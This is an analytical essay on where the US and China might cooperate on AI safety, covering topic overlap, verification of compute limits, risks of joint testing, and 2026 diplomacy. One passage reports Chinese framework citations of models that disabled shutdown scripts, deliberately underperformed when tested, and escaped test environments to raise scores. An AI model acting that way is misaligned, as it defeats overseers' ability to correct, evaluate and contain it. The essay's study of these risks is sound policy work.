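Even an accurate rating of overlap would not show that a topic is worth discussing. The benefit of a dialogue depends on the stakes, the chance that the talks succeed, and what would have happened without them, and overlap mainly affects the chance of success. Talks on reliability, for example, might go smoothly but change very little, because companies in both countries already have commercial reasons to make their products reliable. Conversely, a topic with a weak rating may involve a misunderstanding that is dangerous to leave unresolved.

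Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the working paper, saying that they approach the choice of topics from "one specific angle", significant common ground. Researchers at Tsinghua instead looked for subjects on which the two countries' interests might converge, in a Caixin article written after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. They saw some consensus on basic principles for military AI, but expected more from talks on the social problems that AI creates and on its use against crime and terrorism. Xiao starts from categories of risk and adds the protection of children and the effects of AI on employment, which she thinks may be the least politically sensitive area.

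These approaches partly agree, since the documents, the interests and the categories of risk all support some form of cooperation against criminals and terrorists. That makes the topic a safer choice than if only the document comparison supported it.

A government may write about a risk without being willing to accept limits because of it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks that addressing catastrophic misuse will require cooperation in the long term, but rates China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as low. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* is less pessimistic, saying that Beijing has put AI safety much higher on its agenda but has not made up its mind about it. If the speaker is right, Chinese documents that mention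 a risk may reflect an open debate more than a settled position, which is a decent reason to talk but makes it hard to predict from the documents what China would sign.

### Which ratings would change today

The authors collected their documents five months before TC260 released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The third version is probably the best single addition to the Chinese evidence. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow in overseeing AI products.

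The rating for dangerous capabilities would probably be higher today, at least for cyberattacks. TC260 now warns that AI lets unskilled attackers carry out complex operations with plain-language instructions, and that an AI agent with a legitimate task could form the intention to attack a system by itself and then do so. Xiao's account of the new American documents also puts cybersecurity first. Cyber misuse might well get a strong rating today if it were a separate topic.

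Moderate still seems the right rating for loss of control, though this topic is harder to judge. The Chinese texts have become far more specific about it. Sheehan and Singer already saw growing concern in the 2025 version. In the 2026 version, TC260 cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores. It calls for attention to AI that improves itself and for research into shared principles on catastrophic risks. However, according to AI Safety in China, a large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control from human-level AI as a medium-to-low concern because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The bigger gap may now be on the American side, since Xiao's summary of the June documents does not mention loss of control.

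Biological weapons might also move up. The first version of the framework already mentioned that AI could lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons, and a September 2026 issue of AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from AI in biology. The real difference in 2024 was that Chinese evaluators weren't measuring uplift, and it would take a close reading of the testing rules to know whether they have begun to.

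The rating for external auditing could also rise. TC260 complains that outsiders find it hard to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a CCTV News report republished by 央广网, an official from one of the drafting bodies says that the assessment system combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Another official says that regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails is still lacking. The Trump administration also wants evaluations of frontier models. But a strong rating would be premature, because checking for illegal content is different from checking for dangerous capabilities.

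Privacy would probably remain a weak area of common ground. TC260 describes several risks to personal data, including models that leak information stored in their parameters and models that give false information about real people, but Xiao's account of the American documents includes nothing comparable. Reliability would still have plenty of Chinese support, since TC260 covers hallucination and poor robustness, but new sources would be needed to show American support. The common ground seems to have moved from the quality of AI products towards security. This strengthens the case for government talks and leaves the recommendations on standards and provenance more dependent on companies.

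## The case for cooperation between rivals: leakage risks, verification and joint testing

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines whether talks on AI safety would help a rival build better AI. Similar wording in US and Chinese documents can suggest a topic for talks, but it doesn't show whether they would carry this risk. Siddiqui and Ben Bucknall of Oxford are equal first authors of the paper, and the other twenty authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the IDAIS conveners.

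Their case for cooperation has three premises:

1. Some AI risks cross borders, so no country can manage them alone.
2. Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before, when both expected to gain.
3. The risk of cooperating depends on the topic, and some topics give a rival little advantage.

If all three premises are true, the two countries can cooperate on carefully chosen topics while competing on the rest. Most of the paper concerns the third. The authors chose not to estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area, so at most they show where it would be fairly safe. A government would still have to assess the benefits itself.

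Siddiqui and his co-authors use "cooperation" for both coordination, where each party pursues a shared goal separately, and collaboration, where the parties do the work together. Ministers who sign a joint statement are coordinating. The British and US AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested a model together. Coordination is usually easier for rivals because neither needs access to the other's systems.

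### The Cold War precedent

Bucknall and colleagues cite two cases of US–Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which helped the two governments make progress on arms control. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a weapon. Both countries had an interest in avoiding an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

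AI often doesn't meet that last condition, because some safety techniques also improve the model. A lock on a warhead, by contrast, doesn't make the warhead more powerful. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can make it both safer and more useful.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in other ways too. Seismometers in another country can detect a large underground nuclear test, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. Governments controlled the warheads, while private companies build most of the leading AI models. A thief can also copy a model, but not a warhead.

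Even successful arrangements may not last. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, also cited as a precedent, let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The precedents show that rivals can cooperate on technical matters, but they are weak evidence that such cooperation would work for AI.

### Four risks of cooperating

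The authors list four risks that they consider especially relevant to AI safety research, without claiming that the list is complete:

- The research could advance the most capable AI systems worldwide, including their harmful abilities.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leader, either through its results or through access to knowledge and resources.
- It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology. To estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail.
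- It could give a partner an opportunity to cause harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The first two risks worry different people. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would worry about a discovery that improved every country's models equally, while the US government would worry about one that mainly improved Chinese models.

### How the four research areas fare

The paper assesses four research areas for these risks. It describes verification and protocols as "less-challenging areas" than infrastructure and evaluations, but doesn't advise rivals against cooperating on the latter two.

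| Research area | Judgement | Main reason | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Less challenging | It can be limited to claims that both parties already know about | Inspectors learn secrets, or a partner builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols and best practices | Less challenging | They mostly write down existing knowledge | Countries shape the rules to suit their own companies |
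| Shared infrastructure | More challenging | Computers and software have many uses | A partner misuses or tampers with them |
| Evaluations | More challenging | Tests can reveal sensitive knowledge or ways to improve a model | Joint tests may require privileged access to models |

Protocols include a common definition of an AI incident and standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Experts could agree on such standards while each company kept its own defences secret. But protocols are low-risk largely because they contain little new, so they are probably less useful against the newest dangers.

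The risks of sharing infrastructure vary more. Software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot, probably exposes few secrets. A shared computing cluster, which the authors compare to the physics laboratory CERN, could run large safety experiments but could also train a harmful system. But each partner could more easily notice what the other was doing on it.

Weapons evaluations are the hardest area for cooperation. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, and their methods can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is a valuable testing technique, and some reasoning models now have that instruction in their system prompts. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities can also involve national security information. Even a reliable score could help someone trying to build a dangerous model by showing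 whether they were getting closer. Tests for false or biased content carry much less of this risk.

Verification is better suited to cooperation than weapons testing mainly because it can be limited to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a developer trained a model on the dataset it declared, whereas a weapons test explores what the model can do. This advantage is smaller for verification methods that uncover properties the developer didn't know about. The paper's judgement also covers only joint research on inspection methods, not letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre.

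The topics paper recommended that the two governments discuss testing for dangerous capabilities. This is compatible with the ranking, despite the apparent conflict, if officials compare how they run tests and which results would alarm them but keep the most sensitive questions and techniques to themselves.

### What a verification scheme would have to show

Suppose the two governments agreed that no developer would use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model without notifying both of them. (The limit and the figures below are only for illustration.) A data centre has 50,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity:

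50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second

At that rate, a single training run would reach the limit after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. To show it had kept the agreement, a country would need to prove that it had declared all its relevant chips, that the records of their use were accurate, and that no training run had passed the limit, even one split into several parts. It wouldn't need to reveal the model, the training data or the code. In principle, tamper-resistant meters could count the computation used and report only whether a run had passed the limit.

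The first of these is probably the hardest to prove, because an accurate meter in one building can't detect chips in another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks of chip shipments as a fallback and describe the development of hardware verification as "nascent". They also worry that a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built system and use it to fake compliance. To guard against this, they propose developing the system in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

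### Siddiqui's own view

In his March 2026 interview with Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Siddiqui argues in his own name that the United States and China need verification because they don't trust each other, much as in nuclear arms control, and that any future agreement between them on the use of advanced systems would depend on it. He considers the risks of working together on verification relatively low and the potential gains in managing catastrophic risks significant. His view of the gains goes further than the rivals paper, which does not measure them in any area.

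He also thinks the AI safety summits have lost momentum as attention has moved from safety to "action and impact", which fits his preference for narrow talks among a few countries. He wants AI institutes and national laboratories to run more joint tests, in pairs or in groups that might include Singapore, China and the United Kingdom. He also wants them to build shared testing capacity and a common vocabulary for AI risks, which so far exist mainly within the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

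Joint testing is a bolder idea than Siddiqui's work on verification, since the paper he co-wrote lists evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation. It would make sense to start with something less sensitive than weapons, such as how models behave in different languages, where international work would be particularly useful according to the paper.

SAIF has similar priorities. *Safe AI Forum*, a page by the research fellowship programme MATS, lists possible projects on how Chinese and Western institutions could align their safety tests or recognise each other's, and on incident reporting, joint investigations, crisis management and verification. The listed mentor is Yawen Duan, another SAIF researcher, so the page is evidence of SAIF's agenda and not of Siddiqui's own plans.

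### Objections

**Talks may leak technology.** The country that leads has more to lose from an exchange, and even specialists find it hard to separate safety from capability. A researcher who explains why a safety method works may reveal how the underlying model works. In June, Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the official contact with China on AI, sees losing the lead as the main danger.

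The best reply to the worry about leakage is to choose narrow topics and compare any leakage with the exchange that already takes place. According to Bucknall and colleagues, US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of US researchers on AI safety papers since 2017, although most US safety papers have no foreign co-authors. A workshop on measuring computing power would add little to this exchange. But the reply is much weaker for unpublished methods from the leading companies, and it depends on participants keeping to the agenda.

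**China's commitments may be mostly talk.** The safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in CAICT's first round in 2024 were voluntary. Chinese officials also have reasons to talk about safety that have little to do with catastrophe, since talks raise China's standing and could become a bargaining chip in trade negotiations. In *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Lawder (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that Beijing wants to discuss guardrails only because the US is ahead.

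Supporters of cooperation can accept much of this. They don't need China to be sincere if each side benefits from keeping the agreement and can catch the other breaking it. American sincerity is open to doubt too. The objection is a good reason to distrust broad declarations, but it strengthens the case for verification.

**Unverifiable promises may slow only one side.** If American companies obeyed a limit on training and Chinese companies secretly ignored it, the agreement would be worse than no agreement. Cheating might also be harder to hide in the United States, because it has a freer press and independent courts. Methods for checking computing use are immature, and according to the paper, formal proofs that a system meets its specification are inadequate for language models.

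For now, this seems decisive against a strict limit if nobody can verify compliance. It's much weaker against measures that help a country whatever its rival does, such as protecting its own models from theft. It makes sense to start with those measures, develop verification alongside them, and accept limits on training only once both sides can check compliance.

**Politics may block agreement whatever the experts find.** On 16 November 2026, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. At the summit, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing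 politics in Washington as threats to the improved relations.

Experts can't remove these obstacles, but they can have workable proposals ready for when leaders want them, and leaders sometimes do. The Shenzhen meeting, for example, went ahead despite the new curbs and produced an understanding on military AI. In September, US officials had kept chip export controls out of the talks on AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Separating the subjects seems to have helped, though a serious dispute over chips could still end both sets of talks.

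### What the two governments have done

In November 2023, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called many AI risks "inherently international". Presidents Biden and Xi also discussed AI at a summit that month. Officials from the two countries held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

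Official contact increased in 2026. At the Beijing summit in May, the two delegations discussed guardrails, and Bessent announced a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. China's commerce ministry said that in September the two governments held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

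Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, set up a regular AI dialogue and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *'Always under human control'*. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it an AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

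China seeks wider rules alongside the bilateral dialogue. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would involve sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the testing would take place before release. It also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

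After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement's scope is unclear because he refers first to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is still wider than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's article doesn't mention a session of the new AI dialogue, although the White House had promised one by November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes a warm meeting that left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

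Several of these steps resemble proposals that Siddiqui has supported:

| Official step | Similar proposal | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol against misuse by non-state actors, May 2026 | Government talks on such misuse, in the topics paper | Close |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Common incident definitions and reporting, in the rivals paper | Partial |
| Sharing of testing methods, announced November 2026 | Joint tests by national institutes, in the Fudan interview | Partial |
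| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | None of the rivals paper's four research areas | Different topic |

The resemblance doesn't show that he influenced either government.

The incident channel also lacks details that Bucknall and colleagues, in the rivals paper, consider necessary for any reporting scheme: which incidents count, how serious they must be, and who shares what with whom. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). None of these announcements mentions verification, the area Siddiqui considers most promising.
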